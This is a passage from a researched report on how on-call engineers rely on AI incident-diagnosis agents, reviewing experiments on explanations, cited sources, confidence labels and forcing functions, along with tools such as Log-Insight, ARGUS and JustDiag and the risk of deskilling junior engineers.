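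The post gives some support to the last possibility. It says the engineers spent most of the 28 minutes working out whether their own release had set off the alerts, so their time includes confirming the cause. The agent's eight minutes end with a report that named the "likely culprit" with a confidence of 0.91. An engineer would still have needed to check that report, so it could have saved her at most 20 minutes minus the time for the check. Grafana Labs also sells the agent and chose which incident to write about.

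The same incident includes a clearer case of people approving an AI's mistake. An AI wrote the faulty database query, which passed automated tests and what the author calls a thorough review. The reviewers weren't diagnosing an outage, but they missed the mistake even though they had time to check.

### Claims that engineers rubber-stamp AI

In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a talk at the reliability engineering conference SREcon, Vladyslav Budichenko said that engineers trust AI without verification. He adds in his slides that keeping a human in the loop doesn't work because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions". The slides give no source for either claim. Beside them is another unsourced claim, that 97% of AI-related breaches stemmed from a lack of human oversight, but this is about security breaches rather than diagnoses. Another slide reports that the best agent in one test found the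 right cause in only 11.34% of 335 failures. That agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and the result doesn't show what engineers would do with its answers.

Grafana Labs makes a milder version of the claim. It lists automation bias among the effects of AI-written code, saying people assume the output is right because it looks right. It gives no figures beyond its own incident.

The existing records don't support the strongest form of the claim. The university's security analysts changed a third of their AI companion's verdicts, and Palcuie kept correcting Claude. But the records don't show that rubber-stamping is rare either, because the analysts accepted every "benign" verdict and Palcuie is an unusually experienced user.

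Reed comes closer to a documented case of harm, although it concerns a fix rather than a diagnosis. He collected the story from other incident specialists and didn't work on the incident himself. A team had two versions of the same service, one written in Java and the other in Go. The Go version mishandled some data, so during the incident the team asked an AI to copy the missing feature from the Java version. They used AI because they knew little Go, which also made its code hard for them to review. The new code had no tests, and it caused a second incident that took days to clean up.

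Reed estimates that this made the incident two to three times longer, but says he can't prove it, since nobody knows how long the team would have needed without AI. He is more certain that the incident commander, who didn't know the team was using AI to write the fix, would probably have looked for someone who knew Go if told.

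## How explanations, cited evidence and confidence labels change reliance

An AI diagnosis's explanation, cited evidence and confidence label could help an engineer notice that the diagnosis is wrong, or could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In the nurse experiment, highlighting the relevant data made no significant difference when the screen also showed a prediction. Other experiments have found effects in both directions.

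Most of these experiments tested online workers on short tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers. In these experiments, an "explanation" means the supporting details that accompany an answer, which may not describe how the AI reached it.

### Explanations that made people agree more

Before 2020, several studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by using an AI about as accurate as its users.

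Researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Some workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

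Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some groups also saw an explanation. For a review, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for a logic question it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw the AI's reasons for its answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

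The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on that task unaided. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. They could learn this quickly because the software showed them after every review whether they had been right, whereas an on-call engineer may wait days to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

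When the AI's confidence was below a threshold, the researchers also had the software highlight words that supported the opposite answer, alongside those that supported the AI's. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

This AI was a text classifier from before the chatbot era, and today's agents write far more fluent explanations. But newer work has found the same pattern. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, more detailed assessments with explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice about equally.

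### Explanations that exposed mistakes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations did reduce overreliance under some conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of a right answer, a trade-off much like the one for on-call checks. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people have little reason to check it.

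To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

The first of their five studies had 340 participants and used three sizes of maze:

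| Maze | Effect of the highlighted route on overreliance |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 squares | no difference |
| 25 × 25 squares | no difference |
| 50 × 50 squares | lower overreliance |

The researchers had also predicted a reduction for the medium mazes, so the result only partly confirmed their theory. It still makes sense, because the exit of a small maze is easy to find by eye, while in a large maze following a colored line and looking for a wall is much quicker than solving the maze.

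In their later studies, overreliance fell more when the explanation was a highlighted line than when it was written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to check. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

This helps reconcile the maze results with those of Bansal and colleagues. A highlighted route through a maze replaces a long search with a short check, whereas a highlighted phrase in a beer review saves the reader little work, because she still has to read the whole review to know whether the phrase is representative.

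But the maze experiment was unusually favorable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a mistake anyone could see, such as a route through a wall. In the checkout incident, the engineer could read the AI's whole evidence list carefully and find no mistake that obvious.

### Whether an explanation lets people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. On this view, it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning. A faithful description may help a developer debug the AI, but it doesn't show the user whether a particular answer is right.

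They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science, which are solutions that can be checked quickly even when they are slow to find. For example, it can take a very long time to color the points of a large network with three colors so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished coloring takes only one look at each connection. The highlighted maze route is also a certificate.

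To support the rule, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tests of explanations. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tests, the pair did not do better than either alone. The pair did do better in the remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, but the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce the benefit without any explanation.

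The split may look so clean because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already available. Their standard for success is also demanding, because an explanation could greatly reduce overreliance and still fail if the person and the AI together were less accurate than the AI alone. Their rule is a plausible account of older results, but it needs testing on new ones.

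Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a matter of degree, and incident diagnoses vary widely in how verifiable they are. When an agent reports that a program's image doesn't exist under the given name, the engineer can settle the question by looking up the name. When it reports that a release caused a service to run out of memory, a graph of rising memory doesn't establish the cause. A table of crash counts for the old and new versions would be much more useful.

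Even when an explanation is easy to check, finding an error in it may not show that the answer is wrong. If a highlighted route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is invalid, but another route to the same exit might exist. Similarly, if an engineer finds that a cited log line came from the wrong machine, that piece of evidence is refuted, but the release the AI blamed may still be the cause.

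### Most readers never opened a source

Cited sources can help people verify an answer only if they look at the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people do. They gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong.

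Each answer appeared with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three web pages. The pages were real and relevant, and their information was mostly accurate. Participants accepted Theta's answers at these rates:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
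| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

Adding an explanation made people accept more of both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier experiments. Adding sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

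Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Adding the explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If q is the share of answers that are right, the benefit and the harm balance when

q × 6.5 = (1 − q) × 8.7, so q ≈ 57%

Above that accuracy, people would score better with both. This assumes that they would treat a more accurate AI the same way, and that accepting a wrong diagnosis is as bad as rejecting a right one. If it is twice as bad, the break-even accuracy rises to about 73%.

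Of the 308 participants, 189 (61%) never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had sources. People were slightly less likely to open a source when the answer also had an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

When Theta was wrong, people gave the right final answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they had sources but opened none. Those who opened a source saw accurate, relevant pages but still gave the wrong answer almost two thirds of the time, which resembles the medical students' "looking-but-not-seeing".

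Opening the sources can't explain all of the improvement. With no sources, people corrected Theta's mistakes 19.5% of the time, less often than people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with. They spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

People may check sources more when they know a researcher is watching them. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. They opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks also differed, so observation may not be the only reason. But an engineer who checks every citation in an observed study might not do so when working alone at night.

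Some explanations contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this one, and 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

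Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and each was tied to a particular question, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. The 69.7% is more striking, because the explanations were short and about everyday facts. An equivalent mistake in an incident report would be naming a release at 02:31 as the cause of errors that began at 02:28. Software could easily compare the two times and flag the contradiction, so the engineer wouldn't have to notice it herself.

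Cited sources will probably help engineers less than they helped these participants. Engineers have to infer why a service failed from log lines, whereas participants could find the answer written on a web page about South America. But engineers also know their systems and have more to lose from a wrong answer, which could offset this.

### What Log-Insight's percentages show

Huawei's Log-Insight gives engineers evidence they can check quickly. For each suspicious value in the logs, its report lists the percentage of error logs that contain the value, the percentage of success logs that do, and the ratio between the two. In one example, a machine's network address appears in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues write that an engineer can verify these numbers in the log database in under 30 seconds.

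Ordinary code calculates the percentages and copies them into the report unchanged, so the language model can't make them up. A value counts as a clue if it appears in more than 1% of error logs and is more than three times as common there as in success logs.

Suppose the system examined 1,000 error logs and 9,000 success logs. The machine in the example would account for 153 of the errors and none of the successes, so everything it logged was an error. This is a strong association, but it has several possible causes:

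- The machine is faulty.
- The machine is healthy but depends on a database that has failed.
- It handles only one type of request, and that type is failing everywhere.
- It has a setting that makes it record errors and nothing else.

An engineer who reran the query would get 15.3% and 0.0% in all four cases. She should also ask about the other 847 errors, which came from other machines. Unless the fault somehow spread to those machines, repairing this one would not stop most of the errors.

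The query is still worth running because it can also show whether the percentages in Log-Insight's report match those in the full logs. They may not, because Log-Insight works from a sample that deliberately includes rare kinds of error.

The language model's summary can present an association as a cause. In the same example, an app version appeared in 26.5% of error logs, and the summary described it as "responsible for 26.5% of errors". An engineer who checked the number would find it correct and might overlook the change in meaning.

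These comparisons can still be much better evidence than a list of log lines. Suppose the release in the checkout incident had reached half of the service's copies, and old and new copies were failing equally often. The new version would then appear in about half of the error logs and half of the success logs. The ratio would be about 1, below the threshold of 3, so Log-Insight wouldn't list the release as a clue. The engineer could have seen from the same comparison that the release was an unlikely cause.

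It could also mislead her. Suppose the company had installed the release only in Europe, and a European database then failed for an unrelated reason. If Europe handles 30% of successful requests and produces all the errors, the new version appears in 100% of error logs and 30% of success logs. The ratio is 3.3, so the harmless release becomes a clue. If all of Europe runs the new version, she can't find the mistake by comparing the two versions within a single region, and would have to look for another difference between the regions, such as the state of their databases.

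Sometimes the clues are right when the written diagnosis is wrong. In four of Log-Insight's 110 test runs, the model's list of hypotheses did not include the correct cause. In two of those four, the earlier stages had isolated the signal of the true cause and passed it to the model, which gave more weight to another explanation. An engineer who read the clues as well as the hypotheses might have found the cause in those two runs.

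No controlled comparison shows that the clues changed engineers' reliance. According to qualitative feedback collected by the builders, engineers at first hesitated to act on AI-written summaries during outages, and said that being able to verify individual clues made them willing to use the system. They also used the clues to choose what to investigate next, even when they trusted the overall conclusion. This feedback is a good reason to include such evidence in a report, but it doesn't show whether engineers rejected more wrong diagnoses. Evidence that makes people more willing to use a system could also make them accept more of its mistakes.

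### How ARGUS sets its confidence label

Confidence labels take much less time to read than evidence. The percentages in the beer review experiment were fairly informative because the researchers had used separate reviews to adjust them to match how often the AI was right. ARGUS's label is based on something else.

An early version of ARGUS asked the language model to rate its own confidence. Senja and colleagues found that these ratings were poorly matched to reality and varied when the model diagnosed the same fault again. They replaced the ratings with a fixed rule based on successful queries and three other kinds of source: runbooks, similar past incidents, and background notes on the system.

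| Queries that succeeded | No other source | One other source | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% to under 100% | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

In one test, the researchers planted a fault that caused a high error rate. All 20 of the agent's queries succeeded and all three other kinds of source contributed, so the rule gives a confidence label of "Very High". But the agent's report scored lowest of the ten after the on-call engineer reviewed the scores. Its diagnosis and evidence each only partly met the researchers' standard, and its fixes didn't meet it at all.

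Applying the rule to all ten tests gives seven reports labeled "Very High" and three labeled "High". Both of the diagnoses that were only partly correct were labeled "Very High", while all three labeled "High" were fully correct. The labels therefore didn't distinguish the weaker diagnoses. This doesn't show that a higher label is a bad sign, since two reports picked at random from the ten would both be labeled "Very High" 47% of the time.

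The rule can also lower the label because of an unimportant failure, or leave it unchanged when the agent lacks important access. In the test with a storage volume that was filling up, one of eight queries failed because the agent lacked permission. The agent had already established the cause, but the failure still lowered the label from "Very High" to "High". In the incident with the deleted image, the agent had no way to query the clean-up policy, so no query failed and the label didn't fall.

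Of the six engineers interviewed, two found the confidence label useful because it reflected gaps in the evidence. Three others ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One engineer with experience of high-stakes operations feared that a high label early in an incident would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

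Senja and colleagues explain the disagreement well: the engineers who dismissed the label wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct, which the label doesn't measure. Renaming it "evidence coverage" would at least make this clear. Engineers could then check the missing sources when the value is low, without assuming that a high value means the diagnosis is correct.

To make a confidence label that predicts correctness, a company would need a record of many past diagnoses and the incidents' true causes. If 40 out of 50 diagnoses labeled "High" were right, the label's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. A team that handles a dozen incidents a month would take over four months to collect 50 diagnoses, even if all of them were labeled "High", and the agent might have changed in the meantime.

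### Reports that keep other causes open

A report can also express uncertainty by listing what remains unexplained. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records each investigation's evidence and possible causes, the conflicts between them, and the checks that could tell the causes apart.

JustDiag breaks each possible cause into smaller claims that its agents can test. An agent labels each claim as supported, contradicted, or lacking enough evidence. The system ranks the causes by subtracting contradictions from support. It then marks the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled if further checks seem unlikely to settle it.

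The researchers compared this system with a version that kept no such record, on 66 real incidents from a large data center. Another language model scored the results against accounts that SREs had written:

| | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the final diagnosis | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Quality of the recorded reasoning | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Investigations brought to a conclusion | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
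| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |

The first row is the better evidence of an improvement. The scores in the second row partly reflect the system's design, because the judge model scored how well the output handled evidence, alternatives and contradictions, and the system was designed to record these. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's scores are only a proxy for the truth.

In a smaller test on ten incidents, the researchers removed the links between findings and evidence. The score for recorded reasoning fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the score for the final diagnosis fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. A diagnosis can therefore read almost as well when an engineer can't trace it back to the telemetry, which is a good reason not to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

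In one of the 66 incidents, a surge of network connections coincided with heavy load and storage problems. The version without a record diagnosed a saturated disk and marked the incident resolved. JustDiag, which kept a record, marked it stalled. Its leading explanation was that the surge had overwhelmed the application, but it kept two alternatives open and recommended a check to distinguish between them.

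That report would be more useful to a careful engineer because it tells her which check to run next, but it also leaves her with more to read and a decision to make. Bansal and colleagues found that when an AI was unsure, showing the case for a second answer made people less likely to follow it but not significantly more accurate. Unlike those participants, an engineer can run the recommended check. But if she reads only the favored cause at the top, the alternatives below won't affect what she does. The four research questions in *JustDiag!* concern the quality of the system's output, not how engineers would use it.

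## Procedures that make engineers think before they accept

A report that lists alternative causes helps only if the engineer reads past the first one. Some researchers have therefore added a step that a person must complete before seeing or accepting the AI's answer, which they call a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, or have to rule out an alternative explicitly. The researchers assume that people rarely weigh each AI answer separately, and instead follow their general opinion of the AI. The extra step should make them think about the case in front of them.

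### Three ways to hold back the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested both and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

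Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing functions changed this in one of three ways:

- participants made their own choice first and could then revise it
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
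|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. For the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the most demanding one.

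Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. That loss of about 5 points nearly cancels out the gain of 19 points on the quarter of the questions where the AI was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. On average, though, they disliked forcing only mildly. They rated it more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were not significant.

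Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy mental effort, but the evidence for this is weak. In that half of the sample, overreliance in picking the ingredient fell significantly, from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't significant, but with groups this small the two drops aren't reliably different. Both halves also improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

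### Later tests gave mixed results

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

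People who identified an assumption accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from those who just clicked. In the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, identifying an assumption made people less accurate than just clicking. That model also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on the flawed tasks, so the analysis may contain a coding mistake. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that forcing people to think before they accept worked.

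Participants found the what-if question more helpful, but the group that used it had the highest overreliance. A team that chose a procedure based on which one its engineers found useful could easily pick the wrong one.

Evidence from experts conflicts too. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made their own diagnoses before seeing an AI agent's, while three specialists and three residents used the agent throughout. The physicians who diagnosed first still moved strongly towards the agent's diagnoses, which may have been right where the agent was correct. The two groups also differed in seniority. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. So engineers who decide first could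 still defer too readily to an AI, or hold too firmly to their own diagnoses.

### Evidence for and against several causes

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing only delays the AI's recommendation. He compares an AI used this way to an imagined friend, Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. He contrasts Bluster with another friend, Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it.

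He proposes that AI should work like Prudence. The system would narrow the options to a few without recommending one, and the person would choose which to examine. His sample screen for skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. For one type of cancer, it lists the lesion's bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis and its itchiness as evidence against.

Miller argues that this suits the way experts work, because they start from an intuition and then test it. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. By that standard, it was fine for the engineer in the checkout incident to suspect the release immediately, as long as she then checked whether old copies were crashing.

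Le and colleagues turned the proposal into a working system by giving each finding a numerical weight:

weight = ln(chance of the finding if this is the cause / chance of the finding if something else is)

A positive weight supports the cause and a negative weight counts against it. If the findings are independent, their weights can be added. With invented chances for the checkout incident, the weights for the release would be:

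| Finding | If the release is the cause | If something else is | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory climbs from 02:35 | 90% | 60% | +0.4 |
| Old copies crash too | 5% | 80% | −2.8 |

The total is about −2.4. If the release had a 75% chance of being the cause beforehand, these two findings would lower it to about 22%. The memory graph supports the AI's diagnosis only slightly, because many other faults would produce the same graph.

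The chances are hard to estimate because few companies have had enough similar incidents, whereas Le and colleagues had data on 1,920 houses for their experiment. A language model could guess the chances, but the resulting weights would look more precise than they are.

Their experiment asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. Participants gave the same answer as the AI at these rates:

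| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, no answer | 75.6% | 53.3% |

The gap between the two rates was about 22 points in the third group and 8 in the first, so the third group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also took no longer. But when the AI was right, the third group agreed with it less often than the first group did. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the third format is better than the first only when the AI is right less than about 76% of the time.

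Misleading evidence remained a problem. Le and colleagues report that all the evidence for one house favored a medium price and every participant chose it, although the true price was high. The same could happen in the checkout incident if the agent never looked at the database.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. One of the five groups could click to see evidence for and against this. Its estimates were the least accurate, though the differences could be due to chance, and the group took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people with no AI.

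The result may differ partly because this question had only two answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. People also had to ask for the evidence, and only 63% of the group did so in every round. When explaining their decisions, 92% of participants without AI mentioned a specific fact about the person, compared with 55% of those who could view the evidence. Some of the latter group may have let the AI's evidence replace their own thinking, which Miller's proposal should prevent.

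### What each procedure would cost in an outage

None of these experiments involved on-call engineers, so applying them to incidents takes some guesswork. The last two procedures in this table are common sense or practitioners' advice:

| Procedure | Who tried it in these experiments | Main cost in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | online workers, physicians | about a minute |
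| Wait for the AI's report | online workers | a right diagnosis arrives later |
| Ask for the report | online workers | the engineer may never open it |
| Compare evidence on several causes | online workers | more to read |
| Get a second engineer's independent view | nobody | someone has to wake up |
| Tell the incident commander about AI use | nobody | a few seconds |

The ARGUS engineers' preferred safeguard, extending the agent's authority in steps, is also untested here.

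The incident channel could show the AI's report collapsed, and the engineer would write a one-line judgement before opening it. Suppose this works as well as in the meal experiment, so that she rejects an additional 16% of all wrong diagnoses and 5% of all right ones. Suppose also that writing the line takes one minute, one diagnosis in four is wrong, acting on a wrong diagnosis loses 40 minutes, and rejecting a right one loses 20. The procedure then saves an average of 0.25 × 0.16 × 40 = 1.6 minutes per incident, slightly less than the 1 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 20 = 1.75 minutes it takes. If acting on a wrong diagnosis would lose ten hours, the procedure saves 24 minutes and still takes 1.75. Software could therefore collapse only those reports whose recommended fix is hard to undo.

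In the checkout incident, though, the engineer would probably have written "the 02:31 release", and the AI's report would have seemed to confirm it. It would be more useful for her to write what she would expect to see if her guess were wrong. A newcomer may have no guess, so "don't know" should be an acceptable entry.

The on-call engineer should also keep her hypothesis from the agent until it has finished its diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that doctors' input can make an AI's advice better or worse. If the agent reads her hypothesis in the incident channel and adopts it, its agreement is little evidence that she is right.

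A waiting period would have to start when the engineer opens the channel. In the checkout incident, she took four minutes to reach her laptop, so a three-minute delay counted from the alert would already have ended. She could use the delay to look over the service's metrics, but if the AI is right, customers may see errors for three minutes longer. Making her ask for the report adds only a click, but it could lead to underreliance if she forgets that the report exists.

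Evidence on several causes need not mean a long report. For the checkout incident, it could fit in three lines:

- the 02:31 release: memory climbs from 02:35, but old copies crash too
- the database: not checked, because the agent has no access
- a surge in traffic: request numbers are normal.

The second line would have been the most useful, but it requires the agent to list a cause it can't investigate. The first requires the agent to have looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis. Miller recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with high or medium stakes, when people have time to explore the options. It would therefore suit an unusual outage whose damage is already contained, but not a routine disk alert.

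A second engineer can give an independent view if she sees the symptoms before the AI's conclusion. At night, she might need 15 minutes to wake up and check. If a mistake would lose 40 minutes, the earlier formula for checks makes calling her worthwhile only when the diagnosis has more than about a 48% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would lose ten hours, the threshold is about 3%. If nobody answers, the on-call engineer can still look for a reversible way to contain the damage.

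### Telling the incident commander

Reed asks anyone who uses AI during an incident to tell the incident commander that they are using it and what for. His main example is the incident in which AI-written Go code caused a second incident. The service's original author had left long before, so the team needed outside help with Go. A commander who knew about the AI could have looked for that help.

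That case concerns a fix, so it doesn't show that disclosure helps people reject a wrong diagnosis. Another of Reed's points applies more directly to diagnoses. People judge how much to believe a colleague partly by how hesitant she sounds, but AI text usually sounds confident whether it is right or wrong. If an engineer repeats the AI's diagnosis as "it's the release", the commander can't tell whether she has checked it. Saying "the AI thinks it's the release, and I haven't checked" lets the commander know to ask someone to look at the old copies.

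Disclosure would also prevent the commander from counting the same evidence twice. Two responders might each ask the same agent privately and then both blame the release, which would look like two people reaching the same conclusion independently. But a commander who distrusts AI might dismiss a correct diagnosis once she knows where it came from. The rule also can't help an engineer handling a small incident alone, because she has no commander to tell.

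## Effects on diagnostic skill, especially of junior engineers

Most of these procedures assume that the on-call engineer could diagnose the incident herself. To write down what she would expect to see if her guess were wrong, for instance, she has to know how the service normally fails. An AI that diagnoses first could affect that ability in different ways:

- An experienced engineer gets less practice and becomes worse at diagnosis, which researchers call deskilling.
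- A junior engineer never becomes good at it, because the AI handled the incidents she would have learned from. Elizabeth, in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the observability company SigNoz, calls this "never-skilling".
- A junior engineer does better work while the AI is available, whatever happens to her own skill.

Because of this improvement, a company that looks only at how quickly its juniors resolve incidents could miss either kind of loss until the AI fails or names the wrong cause.

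### Fewer incidents to practise on

The worry that automation erodes operators' skills predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers operators who monitor an automated industrial process and take over when it fails. The designer automates what can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks. When the operator has to step in, something has usually gone wrong, so the work may require unusual actions and more skill than normal operation. But skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and a once-experienced operator may be an inexperienced one after years of monitoring.

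Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situational awareness, updated the argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She considers Bainbridge's warnings still relevant and adds that AI takes over cognitive tasks, is hard for people to understand and adapt to, and has limitations that are hard to see. An on-call engineer who works with an agent therefore has to learn both how the service fails and what the agent's blind spots are, such as the clean-up policy in the *ARGUS* interviews.

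Engineers can lose much of their diagnostic practice when an AI takes over routine incidents. In a hypothetical example, an engineer diagnoses 40 incidents a year, of which 30 are routine and 10 are hard. An AI then diagnoses 24 of the routine ones, and she only approves the results. She now diagnoses 16 incidents a year, or one every 23 days on average instead of every nine. The hard share of those incidents rises from 25% to 62.5%, although their number stays at 10.

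A newcomer loses more, because routine incidents are the ones she can solve. Suppose she needs to work through 80 incidents to become competent. At 40 a year, that takes two years. If the AI diagnoses 24 of those 40, the time she needs depends on how much she learns from its diagnoses. She needs five years if she learns nothing from them, and just under three if each teaches her half as much as diagnosing an incident herself. If reading a good report teaches her as much as finding the cause, she loses nothing.

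Agents that take the page first would reduce practice further. In November 2026, Resolve AI launched Primary On-call, which receives the page, closes the alert or applies a fix where the team's policies allow it, and calls an engineer only when it needs one. The company claims in an announcement published by Business News This Week that the agent handles up to 80% of paged alerts without a human. A Salesforce engineer quoted in the announcement said the figure was more than 70% in his team's early tests, where the agent was not yet the first responder.

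These are a vendor's numbers, and an alert can be closed without its cause being found. But if an agent handled 80% of the 40 incidents, starting with the easiest, the engineer would be left with eight hard ones a year. She would also join each one late, with the agent's investigation attached. In the vendor's own tests on difficult cases, a single investigation by its new model passed 38.8% of the time, so the incidents that reach her may be the ones where the agent's investigation is least reliable.

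AI could also increase the number of incidents. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports on a discussion hosted by Uptime Labs, in which participants pointed out that the number of incidents depends on how many changes a company makes and how likely each change is to cause a failure. If AI-written code led to two and a half times as many incidents of the same kinds, the engineer in the example would be back to diagnosing 40 a year herself. She would get as much practice as before, but 25 of the 40 incidents would be hard.

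### Developers learning a new library

The closest experiment on learning tested programmers who weren't dealing with an outage. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers. All wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors).

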